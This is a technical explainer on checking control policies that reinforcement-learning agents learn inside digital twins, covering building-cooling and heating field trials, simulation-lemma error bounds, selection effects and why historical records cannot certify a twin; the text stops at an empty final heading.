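# Checking decisions that AI agents learn inside digital twins

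## What a digital twin is and what makes a learned decision valid

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a jet engine, a wind farm, a robot arm or the heating of a single house, that engineers keep updating with measurements from that system. The name emerged around 2010 at NASA, where John Vickers and others were planning simulations that would mirror a vehicle throughout its working life. Its use has since spread to factories, hospitals and cities.

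Engineers also use twins to train AI agents. In a twin, an agent can try thousands of ways of running a cooling plant, most of them bad, without overheating a real building. The training produces a rule for running the real plant, but the rule may not work well there. Engineers can check it in several ways, which differ greatly in what they can establish.

### Twins, simulators and models that only receive data

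A simulator is any program that computes how a physical system would behave. Every digital twin contains one, but a twin describes a particular system, such as the house at a given address, and changes when that system changes. An ordinary simulator may describe only a typical house. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a twin as a model that mimics the structure and behaviour of its physical counterpart, takes in new data from it, predicts beyond those data and informs decisions. Two-way exchange is central to this definition. Measurements from the system update the model, and decisions informed by the model alter the system. Those decisions can be carried out automatically, as in the control of a wind farm, or by a person, as when a doctor uses a model of a patient's tumour to plan treatment.

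Writers on manufacturing often define the term more strictly. They use "digital model" when people transfer the data by hand in both directions, "digital shadow" when data flow automatically from the system to the model but not back, and "digital twin" only when data flow automatically both ways.

People use the term "digital twin" more loosely than either scheme does. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) compares one working system with three published definitions and finds that the system fully meets only one. One of the other two requires a full description of the physical system down to the level of atoms, which no working model is likely to provide.

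De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues (2026), in *A digital twin should make a risky claim*, a comment in *Nature Physics*, argue that the term "digital twin" is in danger of losing its scientific meaning. They would reserve it for a computational model that people can update, test against intervention and show to fail. Testing against intervention matters most for learned decisions, because a model can match every reading from a plant that runs as it always has and still be wrong about what happens when someone changes a setting. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also says that a model good enough for monitoring a system may be inadequate for intervening in it.

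### How an agent learns in a twin

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the control of two plants that chill water for air conditioning in large buildings. It uses the standard terms of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The state is the information the controller has at a given moment, here 50 values such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on, updated every five minutes. The action is what the controller then does, here choosing 12 settings. The reward is a number that scores the result, here the negative of the energy the plant uses over the next five minutes, so using less energy gives a higher reward. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that picks an action in each state.

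The agent's aim is a high return, which is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

Here r₀ is the first reward, T is the last step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a unit of energy saved an hour from now counts about 89% as much as one saved now, and a unit saved a day from now counts about 6% as much. Luo and colleagues set γ to 1 and end the sum at a fixed horizon, partly because building managers find that easier to understand.

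During training in a twin, the simulator starts from some state, the policy picks an action, and the simulator computes the state five minutes later and the energy used in between. The last two steps repeat until the run, called a rollout, ends. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that led to high returns more likely, and a new rollout begins.

The two cooling plants had no accurate simulator, so Luo and colleagues' agent learned from the plants' own records and from live operation, at about 300 data points a day. A twin removes that bottleneck. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a policy for an occupied three-storey house in Madrid, using a twin that they built in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. Each rollout was one winter, from 15 November to 15 March,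 with a decision every half hour: some 5,800 decisions. Training ran for 200 winters. (Their model is a twin in a fairly relaxed sense. When its humidity and sunshine did not match the house's sensors, the researchers corrected it by hand, which in the manufacturing vocabulary puts it nearer to a digital model.)

### Verification, validation and purpose

Verification means checking that a program or policy meets its specification. Validation means checking that a model or policy is good enough in the real world for its stated purpose. For the Madrid twin, verification would establish that the code solves its heat-flow equations correctly, and validation would establish that those equations describe this house closely enough. For the policy, an engineer might verify that it never requests water hotter than 45 °C, whatever the sensor readings, but would still need to validate that it keeps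 the bedrooms warm.

*An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) explains what "for its stated purpose" in that definition involves. The modeller names the outputs that matter for the question and, preferably before building anything, sets a tolerance for how far each may differ from the real value. The modeller then tests the model under many sets of conditions, since it can be valid under one set and invalid under another. A single failure within the intended range makes the model invalid for that range, while any number of passes leaves some doubt about untested conditions. A claim that a twin has been validated is therefore incomplete without the question, the conditions and the tolerance.

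Luo and colleagues trained neural networks to predict a plant's energy use from its state and the chosen settings. Most of the historical data came from a fixed set of control rules, under which many settings hardly ever changed. The networks reached a low prediction error, yet their predictions often did not depend on the settings. Such a model could forecast the plant's consumption under the old rules, but it could not help anyone choose a setting because it predicted the same energy use for every choice. The prediction error did not reveal this problem. The team found it by changing one setting at a time (the chilled-water target by half a degree Fahrenheit, for example) and comparing the change in predicted energy with what cooling engineers expected.

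Validity also declines over time. Dirt and mineral scale slowly reduce a chiller's efficiency until cleaning quickly restores it, and temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. The National Academies committee therefore expects that twins may need continual validation, while an ordinary simulation might need only one round.

How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on its purpose. Nan Jiang's *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) recalls a conversation about controlling a wireless network. Jiang, who works on the theory of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), suggested building a simulator first. A collaborator objected that modelling how radio beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator had in mind a high-fidelity twin for training the policy that would later run the network. Jiang wanted a crude simulator for testing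 the software, including the data collection, the learning algorithm and the final evaluation. The team would then discard the policy trained in that simulator and train the real one on data from the network.

The two uses need different checks. A twin that produces the policy to be deployed must model the network accurately. The crude simulator can be wrong about radio waves, but it must reproduce the restrictions that the team will face in reality. If engineers cannot rewind the real network to an earlier state, the software must not rewind the simulated one either. With a faithful twin, rewinding is acceptable because the learning is finished before the policy runs on the real network.

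### Four claims about a learned decision

Reports of success with a twin tend to run four claims together:

- The twin predicts the real system well.
- The policy does well in the twin.
- The policy does better on the real system than the incumbent, meaning the controller now in charge.
- The policy stays within safety limits on the real system.

Each can be true while the next is false.

An accurate simulator does not guarantee a good policy, even inside the simulator. Before they modelled the Madrid house, Manjavacas and colleagues compared learning algorithms on a house that existed only in EnergyPlus, so the simulator matched it exactly. With full control of the heating, the best algorithm left the rooms on average 0.30 °C outside the comfort range and the worst left them 0.91 °C outside, although both learned from the same simulator.

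A good score in the twin also does not guarantee that a policy will work in the real building. Some policies for the Madrid house needed readings of diffuse sunlight and of the temperature of the water returning to the heat pump. The house's sensors could supply neither, so those policies could not run there however well they scored in the twin, and the team had to retrain without the two readings. The retrained policy controlled the heating from 24 March to 5 April 2026. It kept the rooms close to the desired range, though temperatures often reached or exceeded the upper limit. The team attributes the high temperatures mainly to spring sunshine.

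That is a respectable result, but it doesn't show whether the policy is better than a conventional controller. The researchers didn't run one in the house for comparison, because a heated floor stores so much warmth that one controller's choices still affect the temperature during the next one's turn. In the twin, the policy did worst in the coldest months, when one bedroom fell as much as 2 °C below its lower limit. The real trial took place in spring, so it could not show whether the real bedroom would also get too cold in winter.

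Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned policy and the plant's existing rules for three months at each of two sites, then compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned policy used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts this as evidence for learned control of commercial cooling, but notes that it comes from two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Such field experiments are uncommon. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) cites two surveys of research on uses including power grids, traffic control and smart factories, which found that most of it relies on data from simulators.

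A policy can also beat the incumbent and still break the limits. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), a learned controller trained without a simulator ran the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana for a month. It used 20.9% less energy than a constant thermostat setting would have (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%). It also kept the house cooler, which presumably accounts for some of the saving, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. A more conventional controller, which planned ahead with a fixed model of the house, saved 18.1% and kept comfort acceptable. Breaking the limits would be much more serious for a robot arm working beside people.

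The way engineers write the reward has much to do with this. In the Madrid house the reward at each step was

r = −ωλ_P · P/√(1 + C) − (1 − ω)λ_C · C

where P is the heat pump's power draw, C is the average number of degrees by which rooms fall outside their comfort range, ω (set to 0.75) weighs energy against comfort, and the two λs put both terms on a similar scale. Energy costs the policy less when rooms are uncomfortable, which encourages it to heat them. But discomfort has only a price here. A policy that lets one bedroom go cold can still collect a high return if it saves enough elsewhere.

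Luo and colleagues handled limits separately from the reward. Their system had to respect 59 limits on settings and 24 limits on later sensor readings. It could guarantee the limits on settings by discarding any forbidden setting. For the limits on sensor readings, it discarded settings that it predicted would cause a breach, so a wrong prediction could still allow one.

A rough model can evidently be enough for learning a valid decision. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes how Silvestri and colleagues trained a policy in a very simplified thermal model of a real building. Over a two-month cooling season in that building, the policy improved temperature control by 68% relative to the best rule-based controller, with no increase in energy use.

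### The sim-to-real gap and the evidence that bears on it

The phrase "sim-to-real gap" covers two differences, and Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give them separate names. The reality gap is the difference between how the simulator and the real system behave. In the Madrid twin, valves moved instantly, while the real ones took a minute or two, and the original model left out the steam that drifts through the house when someone showers with the bathroom door open. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy π:

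gap(π) = |J_twin(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the return that the policy earns on average. The reality gap never closes completely, and it does not have to, provided that the policy can tolerate what remains of it. A small performance gap, for its part, is no proof of quality: a policy that does equally badly in both places has a gap of zero.

Simulator exploitation occurs when a policy scores well because of behaviour that the simulator allows and the real system does not. Training reinforces whatever raises the return, so it tends to produce policies that rely on simulator errors that raise it. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that moving such a policy to a real robot can endanger the robot and people nearby.

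Engineers can draw on eight kinds of evidence about a learned decision:

- Theory puts bounds on how much return a given error in the twin can cost.
- Recorded data from the real system allow a comparison between the twin's predictions and what happened.
- Case reports document the flaws that agents have exploited in simulators.
- Tests inside the twin can expose exploitation and verify the policy against its specification.
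- Experiments between simulators train a policy in one and test it in another, which takes the place of the real system.
- Paired trials run the same policy under matching conditions in simulation and on the real machine.
- Off-policy evaluation estimates how a candidate, the policy proposed as a replacement, would do from data collected under the incumbent.
- Checks during operation and results in the field bear directly on whether the policy beats the incumbent and keeps within its limits.

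## Theory: how errors in the twin become errors in decisions

A twin that predicts the next five minutes almost perfectly can still be far off about the next day, because each prediction starts from the one before. If engineers know how wrong the twin can be at a single step, they can use the simulation lemma to calculate an upper limit on the gap between any policy's performance in the twin and its performance in the real system.

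### The simulation lemma

The lemma comes from Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, who were studying exploration. Their agent enters an unknown environment, builds a model of the states it has visited often, and plans inside that model. Kearns and Singh needed to know how accurate the model had to be before the agent could rely on its plans. They supposed that every transition probability in the model (the chance of moving from one given state to another under a given action) lies within α of the real one, and that every average reward does too. They proved that the return of any policy in the model is then within ε of its real return, provided that α is no larger than about

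(ε / NTG)²

where N is the number of states, T is the horizon and G is the largest return possible over that horizon.

This is a severe requirement. In a system with 1,000 states, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount γ of 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. To guarantee returns within 10 of their true values, the model must have every probability correct to less than one part in a trillion, ignoring a constant factor. Kearns and Singh wanted to show that the requirement grows as a power of the problem's size, not exponentially, and weren't proposing that anyone build such a model.

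The number of states matters here because an error of α in each of N probabilities can add up to Nα. Later versions of the lemma measure the total error directly, and N drops out. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version equivalent to this one, for any policy π and rewards between 0 and 1:

gap(π) ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γp/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_R is the twin's largest error about the average reward, and p is the largest share of probability that the twin puts on the wrong next state, over all states and actions. If a real chiller has a 10% chance of shutting down at the next step and the twin puts the chance at 9%, the twin has misplaced 1% of the probability. (Papers usually give the L1 error, which is the sum of the absolute differences and is twice p, so 0.02 in this case.)

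The first term adds up a reward error of ε_R at every step, with later steps counting for less. The second is larger because a run that goes to the wrong state can lose all the reward it would have collected from then on, up to 1/(1 − γ). This can happen at every step, so 1/(1 − γ) appears squared, and doubling it roughly quadruples the bound. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is often called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or a little over eight hours for a controller that acts every five minutes.

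With no reward error, γ = 0.99 and 1% of the probability misplaced, the bound is 99. Since no return can exceed 100, this guarantees almost nothing. With 0.1% misplaced, the bound is 9.9, which might be useful. With 5% misplaced, it is 495, nearly five times the largest possible return.

### A tighter bound

A bound of 495 on a quantity that cannot exceed 100 suggests that part of the proof is too loose. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) identifies that part and tightens it. The usual proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total reaches 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200, even though misplaced probability cannot exceed 100%.

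Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the twin and the real system. For each state, they compare the probability that the real system is in it after t steps with the probability that the twin is, and take the smaller one. The overlap is the sum of these smaller probabilities over all states. It starts at 1 because both runs begin in the same state. From any given state, their next-state probabilities overlap by at least 1 − p, so each step preserves at least that share of the overlap, and after t steps at least (1 − p)ᵗ remains. With p at 1%, this lower bound is 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200. The rest of the probability is misplaced, and the upper bound on that share keeps growing but never passes 100%.

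In the worst case, the part outside the overlap earns a reward of 1 on one side and 0 on the other, while inside the overlap the rewards differ by at most ε_R. Adding this up over all steps, with the discount, gives

gap(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − p))

For γ = 0.99 and no reward error, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Probability misplaced at each step | Standard bound | Tight bound |
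|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.75 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

Lobel and Parr prove with a small example that no better bound can come from the same information. A real machine earns 1 at every step forever, so its discounted return is 100. In the model, the machine has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down permanently, which lowers its return to 50.25. The gap of 49.75 is the largest the bound allows. The misplaced probability acts like a heavier discount because the breakdowns shorten the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

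The tighter bound improves most on the other when the twin is poor, but both bounds then allow large losses from the resulting decisions. When the twin's errors are small, the two bounds are nearly equal, so the tighter one provides very little extra assurance that a 0.1% error is harmless.

### Why optimising in the twin can double the loss

The lemma compares one policy in two places. An engineer usually wants to know something else: how much worse is the policy that came out on top in the twin than the best policy for the real system? Call the first π̂ and the second π*, and let B be the bound on the gap for any single policy. The twin may underrate π* by as much as B and overrate π̂ by as much as B. Since π̂ has the highest return in the twin, J_twin(π̂) is at least J_twin(π*), and so

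J_real(π*) − J_real(π̂) ≤ [J_real(π*) − J_twin(π*)] + [J_twin(π̂) − J_real(π̂)] ≤ 2B

With 1% of the probability misplaced, twice the tight bound is 99.5 out of a possible 100. If training doesn't reach the best policy in the twin, that shortfall is added to this figure.

A simple case can be almost this bad. Suppose a plant can run in one of two modes. The first actually earns 1 per step, but the twin wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of permanent breakdown, as in Lobel and Parr's example. The second actually earns only 0.02 per step, but the twin wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of settling into a state that earns 1 per step forever. In the twin, the first mode returns 50.25 and the second 50.75, so training picks the second. On the real plant, the first returns 100 and the second returns 2.

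Comparing the candidate with the incumbent is a little easier, because engineers can measure the incumbent's return on the real system. Only the twin's error in the candidate's return then matters. The candidate is certain to be better if its return in the twin, minus B, exceeds the incumbent's real return.

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, give the doubled bound for undiscounted runs of fixed length H, where the loss is at most 2H²p. They also construct a case in which a team tries to reduce this loss by running the simulator's best policy on the real system with random variations and learning from the results. Getting the loss well below the size of the simulator's error then takes a number of real runs that grows exponentially with H.

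A simulator that is too inaccurate to produce the final policy may still be accurate enough to train policies for exploring. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a varied set of these policies in a simulator, ran them on a real robot arm that had to push a puck, and learned the final policy from the resulting data. This approach solved the task in all six trials, while direct transfer from the simulator solved it in none of six. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to put down to luck.

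### The selection effect

B is a worst case, and a typical policy may have a much smaller error, but errors don't average out for the policy that training selects. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. A high estimate can come from a good option or from an error that inflates the estimate, and choosing the highest tends to select for both.

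If several policies are equally good on the real system, and the twin scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring policy is the one with the largest error. On average, its score is too high by about 1.5 with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

Real differences between the candidates reduce the overrating, because a policy that is much better than the rest can be chosen without a lucky error. For three equally good options, the average overrating is 0.85. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the best option is chosen 92% of the time, but the average overrating is still 0.21. Smith and Winkler's 2006 article gave 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case, but a reader found a mistake in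 the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure to 0.54.

This kind of disappointment is also common outside engineering. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2021) note that many empirical studies find that top-ranked options perform worse than estimated. Selection alone can produce this pattern, though people often blame optimism or deliberate exaggeration.

A policy's score in a digital twin can be wrong by chance, because engineers test each policy on a limited number of rollouts, or because the twin itself is wrong. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses the first kind of error for training on randomly varied simulators, where each rollout may have, say, a different friction or mass. The policy that scores best on the sampled variations will, on average, look better than it would over all possible variations. Engineers can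 detect this inflation by scoring that policy again on fresh rollouts. Fresh rollouts don't reveal the twin's own errors, because every rollout shares them. If the twin leaves out a delay in a valve, for example, the score will stay inflated however many rollouts engineers run.

Errors of this second kind are also far from independent. Suppose the errors of any two policies have a correlation of ρ. Part of each error is then common to all the policies and cannot affect which one ranks first, so the overrating due to selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the figures for 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates fall to about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. But the common part remains in the scores. If the twin overrates every policy by 5 points, the ranking is unaffected but the forecast of the top policy's return is 5 points too high.

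In practice the correlation is uneven. Policies that depend on the same flaw share its error, so a thousand slight variants of one policy may count for no more than a handful of independent candidates. That makes the simple figures too high. But training changes a policy little by little in whatever direction raises the score, rather than picking the best of a thousand random policies, so it can reach a flaw that no random draw would have hit. The errors also don't follow a normal curve. A bug that gives a simulated robot free energy could produce an error far larger than three standard deviations. I would treat 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 as an illustration of the mechanism, not as a forecast for any real twin.

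Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. For example, if the true values vary as much as the errors do, an option that scores 4 points above the average should count as only 2 points above it. The adjustment depends on knowing how large the errors are, which one cannot learn from rollouts in the twin.

### Accuracy where the policy goes

An engineer with a year of records from a plant can at least measure the twin's average error on those records. But the engineer may learn little about a new policy from that average, because the policy may take the plant into states that the records don't cover, and because some errors matter much more to a decision than others.

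Take the states first. The standard proof of the lemma works just as well with an average as with a maximum, provided that it is the right average. In the version that Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove,

gap(π) ≤ γp_π/(1 − γ)²

where p_π is the average share of misplaced probability over the states and actions that π itself meets on the real system, with later steps counting for less. So each policy has its own error, even in the same twin. Imagine a twin that is perfect for 99% of a plant's records and completely wrong for the other 1%, which come from a mode that the old rules seldom used. Its average error on the records is 1%. For a new policy that runs the plant in that mode all the time, the error is 100%.

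Dann and colleagues use a coverage constant to extend a guarantee from the records to the new policy. The constant is the largest ratio, across all pairs of state and action, between how often the new policy visits a pair and how often that pair appears in the records. If the ratio is ten, the average error on the records must be multiplied by ten, and a bound of 9.9 becomes 99. If the policy visits a pair that never appears in the records, there is no bound.

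The survey by Luo and colleagues includes a version of the lemma that avoids counting visits. It adds the twin's average error on the records to a measure of how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that produced the records. The resulting bound can be large even when the two policies are nearly the same. Suppose the twin has no error on the records, and the old policy chose between two settings with equal probability. With γ = 0.99, the bound reaches 100 if the new policy chooses one of them 50.25% of the time. If the old policy followed fixed rules, as in the cooling plants of the previous section, any departure from them makes the bound infinite.

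These are upper limits, and actual gaps may be much smaller. The experiments between simulators, described later, measure how error grows with the horizon. According to the survey, researchers who train policies in learned simulators often keep their rollouts to fewer than ten steps, a precaution that these limits explain.

The other reason is that errors differ in how much they matter. A 2026 lecture by Jamieson, who teaches reinforcement learning theory at the University of Washington, gives the lemma as an exact equation instead of a bound:

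Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V

Q is the policy's return from each starting state and first action on the real system, and Q̂ is the same quantity in the twin. P and P̂ hold the corresponding transition probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and V lists the policy's expected real return from each state. The twin's error, P − P̂, is multiplied by V, so it matters only when it shifts probability between states with different expected returns. Even a small shift between a state with an expected return of 100 and one with an expected return of 0 can have a large effect.

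Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background of a scene. A simulator that leaves out the static would do badly on a test of prediction but would still give exactly the right return for every policy. The neural networks for the cooling plants had the opposite fault, because they predicted well but their predictions did not depend on the settings.

### Training a simulator against the policies that would exploit it

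If average accuracy is the wrong target, one response is to train the simulator for a different one. Dann and colleagues propose to look for the simulator M that minimises the worst performance gap over all the policies of interest:

min over M of max over π of |J_real(π) − J_M(π)|

Dann and colleagues treat fitting the simulator as a game. One player chooses the policy whose return the simulator predicts worst, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. The researchers don't aim for a "digital twin", a term they reserve for a simulator that an observer couldn't tell from the real thing. They argue that pursuing one is wasteful when the model has limited capacity, since much of the detail doesn't affect any decision.

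Nobody can solve the game directly, because that would mean running every policy on the real system. The method replaces it with a more manageable one:

1. Collect transitions from the real system and train the simulator on them.
2. Train a second neural network, the critic, to tell real next states from simulated ones. Its scores give an estimate of how wrong the simulator is in each situation.
3. Train a policy to seek out, on the real system, the situations where that estimate is high.
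4. Add the data that this policy collects, and repeat.

Step 3 is justified by a theorem from Dann and colleagues. It uses a task on the real system in which the reward at each step is the simulator's error at that step. The theorem shows that the worst performance gap is at most a constant times the best return in this task. So if even a thorough search finds little error, every policy's return in the simulator must be nearly right. Dann and colleagues call finding the worst gap and maximizing return in this task formally equivalent, but the theorem gives only an upper limit. Errors along a run can cancel, so the policy that meets the most error need not be the one whose return the simulator gets most wrong.

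In practice they also reward the searching policy for doing the task reasonably well. Otherwise it might, for instance, keep exploring how a robot thrashes about after falling over, which is hard to predict and of little use.

In both main experiments, a standard simulated control task stands in for the real system. In the first, the initial data contained too few examples from difficult regions, such as the moment when a foot hits the ground. Across five tasks, the method reduced prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, compared with a model that learned from the initial data alone. On the pendulum task, error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all states, which is the usual measure of a simulator's accuracy, rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

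The second experiment is closer to an engineer's concerns. Each method had a million steps in the "real" environment to build a simulator. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator and tested it in the original environment. Policies trained in their method's simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. The baseline collected its million steps by pursuing reward in the ordinary way, and policies trained in its simulator failed on three of the four tasks.

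The improvement seems to come more from the data than from the new objective. In the second experiment, the critic guided data collection, but the team then fitted the final simulator, a separate model, to those data with a standard prediction loss. In the first experiment, only the new method could collect extra data. A team that wants a twin suitable for training policies could therefore keep its usual way of fitting models and change where it takes measurements.

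Taking those measurements may be the hard part. The method assumes that engineers can run an error-seeking policy on the real system, which is harmless for a simulated pendulum but could be dangerous for a chemical plant. It is also slow, since a million steps at one every five minutes would take nine and a half years. Dann and colleagues suggest that reweighting existing data might help where such exploration is impossible, but they haven't tested this.

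### The error that nobody can measure

Every bound in this section needs a number that engineers don't have. Luo and colleagues note in their survey that the worst error over all states and actions is hard to achieve or assess in practice. It may lie in a state that the plant has never entered, such as two chillers failing together in a heatwave. Even for familiar states, measuring p requires observing the same state many times to see how often each outcome follows, and a plant with 50 sensor readings practically never returns to exactly the same state.

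For a twin that makes definite predictions, p is the wrong measure. If the twin predicts water at 7.01 °C and the real temperature is 7.00 °C, the twin has put all its probability on the wrong state, and p is 100%. Dann and colleagues instead use a distance that accounts for how far off the prediction is. Their bound then also depends on how sharply the return can change when the state changes slightly, which is unknown. They can derive a limit on that only if small differences between states do not grow too quickly from step to step. A walking robot whose foot either just clears a kerb or just catches it doesn't meet that condition.

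The lemma also assumes that the twin and the real system have the same states. The twin of the Madrid house originally had no variable for steam from the shower, so its table of probabilities had no entry for steam to correct.

Some guarantees do not depend on the twin's accuracy, but they need data from the real system and belong with off-policy tests. The bounds here can be used to calculate how accurate a twin must be, and from that, how much testing it would take to check. Suppose a team wants to be sure that a policy trained in the twin loses no more than 5 points out of 100, with γ = 0.99 and no reward error. Allowing for the factor of two, the twin may misplace at most 0.026% of the probability in any state. If the twin leaves out some rare failure, the team would need about 11,600 trials of one action in one state, all without failure, to be 95% confident that the omission is within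 that limit for that action and state.

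## Recorded data: testing the twin against the real system's history

Hardly any team can run 11,600 trials of one action in one state, but most have months or years of readings from the real system. The usual way to check a twin is to test whether it can reproduce those readings.

### Fitting and held-out prediction

Take a hot-water tank whose twin has one uncertain parameter, k, the rate at which the tank loses heat:

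dT/dt = −k(T − T_room)

Here T is the temperature of the water and T_room that of the room. An engineer with two months of overnight readings, taken while the heater was off, would normally proceed as follows:

1. Set February's readings aside and work only with January's.
2. Find the k that brings the twin closest to January's readings, say 0.02 per hour.
3. Start the twin from the first reading of each February night, feed it the recorded room temperatures, and let it run until morning. From 60 °C in a room at 20 °C, it predicts 52.7 °C after ten hours.
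4. Compare the errors with the noise in the thermometer.
5. Write down the conditions that February covered, such as the range of room temperatures.

The twin has to run all night without correction because frequent corrections would hide its faults. If k were twice its true value, the prediction would be off by less than 0.1 °C after five minutes but by about 6 °C after ten hours. Holding out a whole month also matters, because a random split would put almost identical neighbouring readings in both the fitting data and the test data.

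The thermometer's own error limits what this comparison can show. Suppose that error is random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the twin typically misses February's readings by 0.7 °C. If the two errors are independent, the twin's own error is about √(0.7² − 0.5²), or 0.5 °C. If a twin with thousands of parameters missed January's readings, which it was fitted to, by far less than 0.5 °C, that would suggest it had fitted the noise.

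In *Digital Twin Validation*, Wild, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2024) stress that engineers must also check the inputs. If the room sensor hangs above a radiator and reads too high, the fitted k will be too large. The twin may well still pass the test against February's readings, because they come from the same sensor. Wild and colleagues were working on ASIMOV, a European project that trains agents in twins to adjust electron microscopes and optimise unmanned vehicles.

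The choice of error measure can also decide whether a twin passes. A twin that always predicts 3 °C too high correlates perfectly with the readings. The microscope twin's images will never match the real ones pixel for pixel, so the ASIMOV team compared simpler features of the images and checked whether they changed in the right direction when a setting changed. None of these measures sets the tolerance, which Wild and colleagues note has to come from outside the method.

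### Actions that the records leave out

Suppose a cooling plant draws 10 kW for each unit of cooling demand and 5 kW for each step of pump speed. Its control rules always set the pump step equal to the demand. An engineer fits a twin in which each unit of demand adds 15 kW and pump speed adds nothing.

| Demand | Pump step | Real power | Twin's prediction | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
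| 2 | 2 | 30 kW | 30 kW | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 60 kW | 60 kW | Yes |
| 6 | 6 | 90 kW | 90 kW | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 50 kW | 60 kW | No |

The twin matches every reading the plant has produced, including any the engineer holds out, but, like Luo and colleagues' neural networks, it predicts no saving from a change of setting. Another twin, with 5 kW per unit of demand and 10 kW per pump step, fits the records equally well. It predicts 40 kW for the last row, so it overestimates the saving by a factor of two. An afternoon of readings with the pump turned down would distinguish the two twins, but ten more years of records under the same rules would not.

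Here the records at least contain everything that affects the plant's power, but records often leave out something that affects the outcome. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a twin for one make of car, which engineers check against records from a fleet. Hard braking quickly stops a car with new brake pads but sends one with old pads into a skid. The drivers know how old their pads are, and those with old pads avoid braking hard, but nobody recorded the age of the pads.

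In an invented example, half the cars have new pads and stop in 30 m under hard braking, while the other half have old pads and would need 60 m. Gentle braking takes 40 m for every car. All the hard stops on record took 30 m, so a twin that predicts 30 m for every car under hard braking matches the data perfectly, and an agent trained in it learns to always brake hard. That policy averages 45 m across the fleet, worse than gentle braking. A twin that correctly predicts this 45 m average would appear to be off by 15 m when compared with the records.

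The age of the pads is an unmeasured confounder because it influences both the driver's choice and the result but is missing from the data. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) explains the assumption that there are no such confounders. In a hospital, it would mean that the records contain all the information doctors used to choose treatments. The assumption fails if a doctor noticed that a patient looked grey and didn't write it down.

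### Why records cannot certify a twin

Cornish and colleagues define a twin as correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, its distribution of outcomes matches the one that would result from taking those actions on the real system. The twin does not have to predict the outcome of any single run. It is sufficient for planning because it gives the correct probability of each outcome under every plan.

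They then recall a basic theorem of causal inference, which they think is less well known among people who build twins. If the operators did not always follow a given sequence of actions, the records alone do not determine what would have happened if they had always followed it, however many records there are.

The proof constructs a second world that produces the same records. In the car example, the two worlds are two fleets in which the drivers who braked hard stopped in 30 m. If the other drivers had braked hard, their cars would also have stopped in 30 m in one fleet, but would have skidded for 60 m in the other. No twin can be right about both fleets, and because their records are identical, no analysis of the records can tell an engineer which fleet is real.

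Extra assumptions can make certification possible. Choosing actions at random, as in a clinical trial, is one way to satisfy them, because no hidden factor can then influence the choice. Cornish and colleagues prove that data are also free of confounding when the recorded history and the action completely determine the next reading, and they suggest that this condition may be reasonable in some low-level engineering settings.

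That exception is narrower than it may sound. It applies only when the recorded history determines the outcome. In the fleet it does not, even though cars obey deterministic physics to a good approximation, because the age of the pads is missing from the records. The pump example meets the condition, but the test still doesn't work there because nobody ever took the action in question. To certify a twin from records, an engineer needs a complete record of whatever mattered and enough variety in what the operators did.

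### Bounds that hold whatever the records omit

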